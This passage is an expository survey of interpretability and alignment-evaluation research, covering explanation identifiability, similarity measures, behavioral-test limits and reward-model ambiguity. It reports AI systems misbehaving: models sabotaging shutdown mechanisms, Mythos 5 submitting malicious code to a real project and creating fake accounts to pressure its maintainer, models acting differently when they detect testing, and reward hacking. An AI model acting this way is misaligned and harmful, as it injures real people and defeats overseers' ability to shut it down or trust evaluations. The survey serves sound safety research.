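This is strong evidence that the supposed clocks work much more like pizzas than Zhong and colleagues thought, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of network are identical. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recomputed the 2023 measures, the two kinds overlapped but still differed significantly, especially in how they responded to changes in a and b. Some units in the supposed clocks also contained a term that depends on a + b, which averaging alone would not produce. These are differences of degree, and whether they amount to a different algorithm depends on how much detail the definition of "algorithm" includes.

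### Many explanations for one network

The debate about the clock and the pizza involves comparing different networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether even a single network has only one explanation that meets the usual standards, in which case they call the explanation identifiable. They used networks small enough for a computer to list the candidate explanations.

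Their main example is a neural network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three units each. XOR can be computed from simpler logical operations in many ways, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

Méloux and colleagues tried two common strategies. In the first, they looked for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the network's behavior when everything else is removed, and then worked out what each unit in the circuit does. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each had 535.8 interpretations in which every unit acted as a logical operation consistent with its activations. In the second, they started with an algorithm and used interchange interventions to look for its variables inside the network. They tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 mappings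 with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

Larger networks had more explanations. As each hidden layer grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. Training a network to compute several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but adding functions beyond about four did not reduce it further.

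Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, so these totals are not counts of different algorithms. XOR also has only four possible inputs apart from noise, so an explanation has few chances to fail. But the search left out many candidates, including larger circuits and interpretations that spread a variable over several units. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Nobody can make a complete count for a language model, so it is not known whether the problem is better or worse there.

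Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a more general result. If researchers may use any invertible transformation, however complicated, then any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs it, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
2. Different inputs always produce different hidden states, in every layer.
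3. In every layer, there is some hidden state that would lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

The theorem covers only interventions that use values arising from actual inputs, as in the examples above. Researchers normally use this kind of intervention.

The second and third assumptions help explain why the result holds. If the hidden state determines the input, a complicated enough transformation can recover the whole input and compute any variable that the algorithm needs. And if each output can be produced by some hidden state, the transformation can turn a changed variable into a state that produces the output the algorithm predicts. The transformation then computes the algorithm itself, whatever the network computes. The result doesn't apply to the adding network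 with units a + b and c because that network violates the second assumption. It has the same hidden state for (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3), so no transformation can recover b.

The theorem shows only that a suitable transformation exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to find such transformations by training. One task was to complete a sentence such as "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person mentioned earlier. The proposed algorithm's one intermediate variable recorded the order of the two names. With complicated transformations, the algorithm perfectly matched even language models with random weights, which could not do the task. These models violate the theorem's fifth assumption, so the problem also occurs in cases the theorem does not cover.

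The match did not always extend to new data. Interchange intervention accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that the transformation had not been trained on. This suggests that the transformation had learned something about particular names rather than how the model represents their order. In another task, none of the transformations the researchers tried matched one of the algorithms much more than half the time. They suspected that even their most complicated transformation was not complicated enough, so a match that exists in principle may still be hard to find.

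### Narrowing the choice

One reply to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only simple transformations. Most researchers already use linear ones, in which each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones. Some evidence supports this choice. Sutter and colleagues tracked one language model through training and found that linear transformations matched the algorithm better as the model learned the task, while the most complicated ones matched almost perfectly from the start. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable in a nonlinear form.

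But researchers have found nonlinear representations in smaller networks, including one that repeats sequences of symbols, and a linear search would miss them. Linear transformations can also be too permissive. The network that adds a, b and c at once matched both algorithms under linear transformations. Sutter and colleagues found that linear transformations sometimes matched an algorithm more often than the network got the task right, which suggests that even linear transformations can learn part of the task. They lean toward the linear restriction but say they cannot justify it formally.

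Another reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. Méloux and colleagues discuss the view that several explanations are acceptable if each one predicts the network's behavior or helps people control it. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

This seems right when the explanations agree about everything someone wants to predict. But researchers usually know only that the explanations agree on the interventions tried so far. Two explanations that place a variable in different units may predict different effects from damaging one of those units, and two that treat names differently may predict different answers for a new name. So the pragmatic view still requires tests on new inputs and interventions, like the test with new names that Sutter's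 transformations failed.

One can also test whether two networks share an explanation without saying what it is. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, count two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Since nobody can list all such networks, they make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect its behavior on the task. They then check whether a network's hidden states are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network, measuring closeness by how well a linear transformation can turn one set into the other.

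The congruity score is 0 if each network is always closer to its own variant than to the other network. It is 1 if each is closer to its own variant only half the time, because the other network is then as similar as a variant would be.

Sun and Toneva tested the method on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms as transformers, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 variants of each. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score also reflected partial similarity.

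They then compared language models from two families, GPT-2 and Pythia, on completing a sentence with the right name. Earlier researchers had found by hand that the two families use different circuits for this. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between them. A few pairs from different families scored higher, which Sun and Toneva couldn't fully explain.

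Researchers can use the method without interpreting the networks, but they still have to study the networks' internals. Sun and Toneva made variants of the language models using circuits that other researchers had already located. They also proved upper and lower bounds that relate the difference between two explanations to the difference between hidden states. The upper bound is weak when an explanation is so abstract that very different networks implement it, so someone still has to choose the level of detail. If all transformations were allowed, then by Sutter's theorem nearly every network would implement every explanation.

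### Comparing internal representations

Researchers often compare two networks' hidden states and treat similarity as a sign that the networks process information in the same way. One common method, representational similarity analysis (RSA), makes a table for each network of how similar its hidden states are for every pair of inputs, then measures how well the two tables agree.

Braun and colleagues showed that two networks can compute the same function and have very different similarity tables. They mostly studied networks with two layers and no ReLUs, which compute W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices and W₁x is the hidden state. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged but changes the hidden state to QW₁x. If Q is a rotation, the similarity table stays the same, but most other choices change it. To illustrate this freedom,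 they arranged the hidden states for a set of inputs in the shape of an elephant without changing the outputs.

Networks can also have similar hidden states but compute different functions. When Braun and colleagues tried to predict one network's hidden states from another's, success depended mainly on how tightly they had constrained the weights, and less on whether the two networks computed the same function.

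They also found a condition that removes much of this freedom. Suppose a network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, where w₁w₂ = 2. The weights could be 10 and 0.2, or both could be √2. If the input contains random noise with variance σ², the output variance is 4σ² in both networks. Now suppose the input is exactly 1 but each weight contains independent noise with a small variance σ². The output variance is then about (w₁² + w₂²)σ², which is 100.04σ² for the weights 10 and 0.2 but only 4σ² for √2 and √2. The network with equal weights therefore has an advantage only when the noise is in the weights.

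Braun and colleagues proved a general version of this. Among two-layer linear networks that fit the training data as well as possible, those least sensitive to noise in the weights all have the same similarity table. Robustness to input noise does not determine the table, nor does good performance on new data. So if two networks compute the same function and are both as robust as possible to noise in their weights, they should have similar representations.

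The proof does not cover networks with ReLUs, but Braun and colleagues' experiments with digit classifiers were consistent with its result. When they rescaled or duplicated units, or added useless ones, the classifier's outputs stayed the same but noise in its weights harmed its performance more. They suggest that training methods that favor small weights may be one reason separately trained networks often have similar representations.

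A high similarity score can hide other differences in how networks are organized. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained networks to recognize handwritten digits, some with an extra objective that pushed units to specialize in particular digits. Both groups were about 98.5% accurate. They compared each group with ordinary networks using RSA and another standard score, centered kernel alignment (CKA). The average RSA score was 0.958 for the ordinary networks and 0.961 for the specialized ones, and the average CKA score was 0.976 for both.

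The two groups did differ on a measure of how the units' responses are organized, with averages of 0.958 and 0.502. This was expected, since the extra objective was designed to change that organization. Better evidence comes from heavily blurred images, on which the ordinary networks were 31.8% accurate and the specialized ones 28.2%. This gap is small but statistically significant, and it did not show up in the standard scores.

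Bertram and colleagues also found that small samples of neurons could reproduce most of the standard scores. In recordings from the retina and visual cortex of mice, RSA and CKA were close to their maximum with a random 5% of the neurons, so a high score is weak evidence of what the other 95% do. Their own measure compares response patterns without intervening on the network, and they don't claim it identifies the circuits that produce the behavior.

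## Inferring alignment from behavioral tests

Developers test a model before release partly to find out how it will behave afterward. If it behaves well in the tests, they often conclude that it has the goals they wanted, because a model with those goals would have behaved the same way. But a model with different goals might also have passed, so the results can make the conclusion more probable without proving it.

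Suppose an evaluator thinks that a new model has an 80% chance of being reliable (it behaves well everywhere), a 15% chance of being openly bad (it behaves badly everywhere) and a 5% chance of being test-dependent (it behaves well only in tests). Reliable and test-dependent models always pass the tests, and openly bad ones pass 1% of the time. After a pass, the chances are about 94% for reliable, 0.2% for openly bad and 5.9% for test-dependent. The tests have almost ruled out an openly bad model. But a reliable model is still 16 times as probable as a test-dependent one, because both always pass. Repeating the tests would not change that ratio. To change it, the evaluator needs other evidence, such as different tests, knowledge of how training shapes models, or a look at the model's internals.

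### Getting the coin or going right

CoinRun is a platform game that researchers use to study how well agents handle levels they weren't trained on. The player starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward. By default, the coin is always at the right end of the level, next to a wall.

*CoinRun* (2023) formalizes the resulting ambiguity. If R rewards getting the coin and R′ rewards getting to the right end, then R = R′ on every default level. An agent gets the same reward under both, so its score on these levels can't show which of the two it pursues, however many levels the test includes.

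*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) separated the two goals by testing agents on levels with the coin in a random, reachable place. The agents often missed the coin and went on to the end of the level. One agent in *CoinRun* got stuck jumping against the right-hand wall, with the coin in view behind it. The agents' behavior is a failure of inner alignment by Ngo's behavioral definition, because they moved competently through the level but earned little under the original reward function.

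Fewer agents ignored the coin when the 2021 researchers placed it at random in a larger share of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that a little variation was enough. An agent trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could then find it anywhere in the level.

Moving the coin shows that an agent isn't pursuing it, but not what the agent is doing instead. An agent that seeks the right-hand end of the level and one that just keeps pressing "right" and "jump" would both run past the coin. A dead end that requires a short detour to the left could distinguish them, since only the first agent would turn back.

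The researchers could design their test because they knew that the coin was always at the right end of the level in training. Evaluators of language models usually don't know what coincides with good behavior in their tests, beyond the fact that the model is being tested.

### The indistinguishability set

In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proved a theorem about what an evaluator can infer when a model may respond to signs of testing. A hypothesis θ specifies how the model would behave in every possible interaction. An evaluation E covers only some of those interactions. The variable Z represents anything the model can observe that correlates with testing, such as prompt format. A model is called evaluation-aware if its behavior depends on Z, even if it has no intentions or self-awareness.

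Let P_θ(D) be the probability that the evaluation produces the data D if θ is true. The indistinguishability set of a hypothesis θ* is

I(E, θ*) = {θ : P_θ(D) = P_θ*(D) for every possible D}.

If θ* describes a model that behaves well everywhere, its indistinguishability set includes every hypothesis in which the model behaves the same way under E but badly elsewhere. Repeating E any number of times cannot distinguish the hypotheses in the set.

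The theorem has three premises:

1. **Finite tests.** The evaluator sees the model's behavior only in a finite set of interactions.
2. **Possible dependence on signs of testing.** The hypotheses include some on which the model's behavior depends on Z.
3. **A flexible enough policy.** There are two different hypotheses, θ and θ′, that match on all the tested interactions and differ on some of the others.

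The probability of any test record depends on the evaluator's choices and the model's responses. The evaluator follows the same protocol under θ and θ′, and the model responds in the same way by assumption, so every record has the same probability under both hypotheses. E therefore cannot distinguish θ from θ′, and no test that uses only the data from E can show which is true.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with two simulated agents that have to cross a grid without falling into lava. The bridge always has guardrails in the tests but only half the time in use. The first agent avoids the lava either way. The second follows the safe path when guardrails are present and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. In 100,000 simulated test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

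A third agent might have no interest in shortcuts but be unable to find its way without guardrails. The theorem applies equally to this agent, so it does not distinguish a model that pursues another objective when nobody is testing it from one that is merely fragile.

As a demonstration, Santos-Grueiro also modified Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, to answer requests with the label "refuse" if an opening instruction announced an evaluation and "comply" if it announced ordinary use. On new requests, the modified model chose the intended label every time. An evaluator who always announced the evaluation would therefore see only "refuse".

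The behavior depended heavily on the exact wording. When Santos-Grueiro rephrased the opening instructions, the model gave the intended label in only 459 of 2,880 cases. It gave no valid label in two-thirds of cases, and 959 of the 960 valid labels were "refuse", whichever setting the instructions described. The model had therefore learned to respond to particular phrases rather than to being evaluated. An evaluator who varied the wording would soon have noticed something odd.

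### How much the theorem adds

Philosophers have long known that any finite set of observations fits more than one hypothesis, which is part of the general problem of induction. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges this but argues that alignment testing is different because the choice of test can influence the behavior the evaluator observes.

But the theorem's conclusion follows without the premise about signs of testing, because the third premise already supplies two hypotheses that match on the tests and differ elsewhere. In CoinRun, for example, "get the coin" and "go right" agree on every default level and differ on others, though neither involves sensitivity to testing. Logically, then, the theorem adds little to the problem of induction.

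Evaluation awareness makes it harder to infer alignment from behavioral tests. The 3/n bound from random tests holds whatever the model's policy, but it doesn't cover behavior in use if the model acts differently when it detects signs of testing.

Santos-Grueiro also derived a limit on how far behavior in tests and behavior in use can differ. Let V be the largest difference between tests and use in the probability of any kind of action. Let I be the mutual information between what the model observes and whether it is in a test, which is zero if the observations reveal nothing. If tests and uses are equally common, then

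V ≤ √(2I).

For example, suppose the only sign of testing is binary, and an ideal guesser using it would correctly tell tests from uses 55% of the time. Then I is about 0.005 nats, and V is at most 0.1. A model might misbehave in 55% of uses and 45% of tests, but the gap could not exceed 10 percentage points.

This gives evaluators a good reason to make tests resemble real use, including in the tasks they set, since the task is part of what the model observes. But I is an average, so it can be low even if a rare observation clearly shows the model that it is not being tested. If one use in a million contains something that never appears in a test, I is less than one millionth, and a model could still misbehave on that use.

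The theorem's premises are plausible. Every evaluation is finite. Language models process everything in their input, so their behavior can depend on any sign of testing it contains, and the demonstration confirms that even a small model can learn this. The third premise is also plausible, because a flexible model could in principle behave well everywhere except after one particular 40-word sentence. Most people would consider that policy very improbable, but the theorem requires only that it exist. The theorem does not address how probable misleading policies are, which is the practical question.

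One objection is that training tends to favor simple policies, and a policy with an extra condition for tests is more complicated than one without. Santos-Grueiro replies that ordinary training methods produced the demonstration model. This reply is weak, because the model was deliberately trained to show both behaviors. The demonstration shows that a model can learn to depend on signs of testing, but not that it is likely to without such training. CoinRun is better evidence against relying on simplicity, because nobody trained those agents to ignore the coin, and "go right" is arguably the simpler policy.

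Evaluators can still learn much from behavioral tests despite the theorem, and Santos-Grueiro does not claim that tests are useless or that good behavior implies deception. A single harmful act in a test refutes the hypothesis that the model never acts that way. A pass is also strong evidence against the hypothesis that the model is openly bad, as in the example with three kinds of model. The indistinguishability set depends on the evaluation, so a different evaluation can separate hypotheses that the old one could not. In the lava example, removing the guardrails from a few test layouts would have exposed the agent that takes shortcuts.

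Santos-Grueiro concludes that evaluators need evidence from models' internals. Such evidence might distinguish between two hypotheses that predict the same actions but attribute them to different computations. Santos-Grueiro grants, however, that nobody yet knows how to tie particular internal features to reliable alignment. In the meantime, evaluators can often learn a good deal by changing the test.

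### Resistance to shutdown

A dispute about shutdown illustrates this. Schlatter and colleagues gave models a task in a computing environment with a mechanism for shutting them down. Some models sabotaged the mechanism, even when instructed in the prompt to allow the shutdown. The researchers were investigating self-preservation, and the result looks like an example of it.

A model might also sabotage its shutdown because it treats an ambiguous instruction as less important than its task, or because training rewarded it for finishing tasks whatever gets in the way. If ambiguity is the cause, the sabotage should stop when the instruction clearly puts shutdown ahead of the task. If the model is trying to preserve itself, it should sometimes resist even when it has no task left to finish.

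According to *Position*, a paper on evidence in misalignment research, Rajamanoharan and Nanda investigated the behavior in 2025 and traced much of it to ambiguous instructions and incentives to complete the task. *Position* takes the cautious view that the original results do not yet distinguish self-preservation from these alternatives. This seems right, because the alternatives were not shown to explain all of the behavior, and a clear instruction might override a weak tendency toward self-preservation without showing that there was none.

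Sabotage is a problem for anyone who needs to switch a model off, whatever the cause. The right remedy depends on the cause. Clearer instructions might be enough if the model misread its priorities, but they would be a poor safeguard against a model that resists shutdown for its own sake.

### Replaying the Mythos 5 incident

In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, made a more detailed attempt to separate explanations. In July, it had given Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a cybersecurity exercise that required retrieving protected data from a simulated network. The model also had access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to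 a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

During the attack, Mythos 5 described its targets in its written reasoning as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. One explanation is that it would have respected real people but mistook its targets for simulations. If so, knowing they were real should have stopped it.

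Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise, or that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise. Another program simulated the responses to the model's actions, so nothing reached the real internet.

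The added information changed the model's answers but not its actions. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Yet it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. An evaluator who had only asked questions would have concluded that the model understood and respected the limits.

This is strong evidence against the idea that Mythos 5 merely lacked information. Mistaking people for simulations may still have played a part, because the model sometimes described the maintainer as simulated while it carried out the attack. The model's answer to a question may differ from its reasoning during a task.

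When Järviniemi and colleagues also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 attacked in only 3 of 25 runs, so a direct prohibition had far more effect than the facts about the target. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the attack rate is wide, from about 3% to 31%. The summary also contained contradictory statements by then, and limits on a task usually come from the user or the system's operator, not from a model's own notes. The three attacks are worrying, but for these reasons they don't reliably show how often the model would disobey an ordinary instruction.

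The researchers suspect a form of motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion would make its current approach acceptable. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used these arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability is a poor explanation.

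The bias is clear, but its mechanism is uncertain because all the evidence comes from what the model wrote and did. The model may weigh evidence unfairly and then act on its conclusions. Or it may continue the plan in its summary regardless of the evidence and write a justification to go with it. Preventing the attacks might require quite different changes in the two cases.

The problem extends beyond Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in the replays frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap.

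### Measuring evaluation awareness

Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models on 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises, each with a chance to attack someone outside the exercise. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code, the main reason it gave when it did not, and how often its reasoning stated that the results of its actions were fake.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not doing so | Stated that results were fake |
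|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the exercise | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the exercise | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the exercise | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the exercise | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the exercise | Under 10% |
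| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers | Under 10% |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but judging by their stated reasons, GPT-5.5 might carry out an attack if it were easier, while Opus 5.5 might still refuse. The stated reasons may not be the real ones, but an evaluator could test this prediction by removing the practical barriers.

These rates may overstate how often a model would misbehave in real use if it treats its surroundings as simulated, and understate it if the model recognizes a test of its alignment. The first possibility makes GPT-6 Astra's 32% hard to interpret. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, but when asked afterward what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. Later Anthropic models, which attacked much less, raised the possibility far more often.

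The researchers therefore could not say how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from recognizing the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about this.

These figures measure whether models recognize tests, not whether recognition changes their behavior. The 2% could be too low because a model can respond to signs of testing without mentioning them, and the 45% could be too high because a question about the purpose of an exercise may raise a possibility that had no effect during the exercise. Measuring whether behavior depends on signs of testing would require running the same task with and without them and comparing the results.

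Järviniemi and colleagues advise against disregarding misbehavior when a model describes its surroundings as a simulation, partly because some models also describe real use that way. A model that behaves badly only in apparent simulations can also do real damage, as recent accidents show. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models were told during evaluations that they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had in fact connected them to the internet, and they broke into real systems.

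### Whether good scores carry over

Training can also weaken the connection between a test score and behavior elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic examined this in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), using older Claude models and a test made of fictional dilemmas. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training a model to advise people about ethical dilemmas was more promising. It reduced the model's own misbehavior on the test to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing the dilemma.

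The same high score can therefore mean different things, depending on how a model got it. A good result is stronger evidence if the training did not resemble the test. For example, collecting a coin in the middle of a level is stronger evidence about an agent's goal if the agent never saw a coin there in training. But people outside a company rarely know what its training included. Cotra points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether companies' training simply taught their models to game the alignment benchmarks.

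Companies already use test results in arguments about serious risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company does not know about. Besides an alignment assessment, the report draws on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, and an analysis of the training that these models received. Such outside evidence could support the conclusion that a model is reliable rather than test-dependent. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

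METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because the alignment training or the safeguards had worked. They considered Anthropic's evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

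The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but made no redactions. Its reassurance depends on what the models cannot yet do, so it will weaken as they become more capable, even if they keep passing every alignment test.

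## Reward models that agree on preferences

The scores developers use to train a model raise the same problem as the tests they use to evaluate it. People cannot score millions of answers by hand, so developers collect comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and train a reward model to predict these choices. They use its scores in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a language model, the policy, to write answers that score highly. In best-of-N sampling, they leave the policy unchanged, have it write N answers to each prompt, and keep the highest-scoring one.

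The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a person prefers B is

P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

The predicted probability that B is preferred depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if B scores one point more, and 95% if B scores three points more. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the choices in the data as probable as possible.

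Preference accuracy is the share of held-out pairs (pairs not used in training) in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer people preferred. A tie counts as half. Preference accuracy measures extensional agreement on a finite set of pairs, and it treats only the order of the scores as the output.

A reward model can rank preference pairs correctly for the wrong reason. Suppose people judge answers only by whether they are correct, but the correct answer is longer in 95% of pairs. A reward model that scores answers only by word count will be 95% accurate on new pairs of the same kind. A policy trained on its scores will learn to write longer answers, whether or not they are correct.

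### What comparisons leave open

More varied pairs would expose the reward model that counts words, but some ambiguity would remain even with unlimited data. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out how much in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023). A reward function is partially identifiable if unlimited data would rule out some alternatives to it but not all.

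They considered an agent that moves from state to state, earns a reward for each step and tries to maximize its total. Later rewards count for less, because each further step multiplies them by a discount γ between 0 and 1. One way to change the rewards without affecting which policies are best is potential shaping:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here the action a takes the agent from state s to state s′, and Φ gives each state a number called its potential, which is zero for final states.

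For example, suppose an agent can reach an exit through a left room or a right room, and γ is 0.9. Under R₁, entering either room gives no reward, and moving to the exit gives 10 from the left room and 5 from the right. The discounted totals are 0.9 × 10 = 9 for the left route and 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for the right. Suppose we then give the left room a potential of 10 and every other state a potential of zero. Under R₂, entering the left room gives 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, and leaving it gives 10 + 0 − 10 = 0. The left total is still 9, and the rewards on the right don't change.

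Comparisons of complete routes therefore cannot distinguish R₁ from R₂. Both make the left route best, so the ambiguity is harmless to someone who wants a good policy. Giving the start a potential of 2 would lower both totals by 2 and also leave every Bradley–Terry probability unchanged. Comparisons of single steps could distinguish the two functions, because entering the left room earns 0 under R₁ and 9 under R₂.

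Skalse and colleagues give a general criterion for when such ambiguity matters. Let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would produce, and let g(R) be what someone wants to compute from it, such as the best policy. The data suffice for that use if, for all reward functions R₁ and R₂,

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

In other words, all the reward functions that the data cannot separate must give the same result in that use.

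Reward models for language models usually give one score to a whole answer and are trained on people's comparisons of answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt doesn't change how those answers rank, so it doesn't change which one best-of-N sampling picks. The comparisons therefore suffice for best-of-N sampling, but not for finding the prompts that a policy answers worst, because that requires comparing scores across prompts.

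The size of the differences between rewards can matter too. If people always chose the better of two outcomes, their choices would reveal only the order. The same choices could then fit three outcomes with rewards of 0, 1 and 10, or of 0, 9 and 10. An agent choosing between the middle outcome for certain and an even chance of the best or the worst should gamble in the first case but not in the second. How often people choose the worse outcome can show how much worse it is, but only if their mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions rarely hold exactly.

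Ambiguity matters more when the environment changes. Comparisons made in one environment give no information about steps that cannot occur there, so the learned reward for those steps could be anything. Expert demonstrations constrain the reward even less, because they depend only on the average reward of each action. If an action leads to two outcomes equally often, rewards of 4 and 4 have the same average as rewards of 0 and 8. In a new environment where the action always leads to the first outcome, it earns 4 under one reward function and 0 under the other. Skalse and colleagues proved that, with data of this kind, the learned reward can assign any average value to every action whose outcome probabilities have changed.

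### Accurate rewards and bad policies

Real comparisons are finite and cover only a small part of what a policy could do. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) is an early systematic study of the consequences. The researchers used three simulated robot tasks whose true reward functions they knew. The tasks were moving the tip of an arm to a target (Reacher), feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm.

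For each task, they recorded 324 attempts by an expert policy, replacing anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones so that the attempts varied in quality. They used the true reward to label the better attempt in each pair, trained a small network on all 52,326 pairs, and tested it on 1,770 pairs made from other attempts. Then they trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

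| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave a higher average score to the policy that did badly than to the one that did well (45.0 versus 3.4 in Reacher), so poor training of the policies does not explain these failures.

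The Reacher policy folded its arm and spun it very fast. The reward model had correctly ranked an attempt with a folded arm below a successful one. But speed correlated slightly with reward in the training data, so the learned reward rose a little with speed. The policy exploited this by spinning the arm much faster than it had spun in the training attempts.

In the feeding task, let x be the spoon's position relative to the mouth in centimeters, negative in front of the face and positive toward the back of the head. The true reward includes a penalty for distance, −|x|. In nearly all the attempts, the spoon approached from the front, and the learned reward depended on something closer to x. At −30, −10 and 0, the two are equal, but at +10, −|x| is −10 and x is +10. Both rewards rank positions in front of the face in the same order, so no number of comparisons between those positions can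 reveal the difference. A policy trained on −|x| stops at the mouth, while one trained on x keeps moving the spoon toward the back of the head. The real task also had other rewards, such as one for food that reached the mouth, which may be why the policy still succeeded 60% of the time.

Tien and colleagues found the error by measuring how the learned reward responded to small changes in each input. The score should have started to fall once the spoon moved back past the mouth, but it kept rising. They also measured the distance between learned and true reward functions. In the feeding task, a reward model trained on comparisons with some random mistakes was closer to the true reward than one trained on perfect comparisons in situations from the comparison data (distances of 0.136 and 0.165). In situations that the policies reached during their own training, the model trained with mistakes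 was further away (0.164 and 0.130).

The CoinRun agents trained on the correct reward and still learned to go right, whereas in Tien's experiments the reward itself was wrong. However, in a running task whose true reward depended almost entirely on speed, the reward model trained on the largest data set correctly gave the better policy a higher score. Tien's reward models were also small networks trained from scratch on a few dozen measurements at most, while reward models for language start from networks that have already learned a great deal about text.

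### Same data, different generalization

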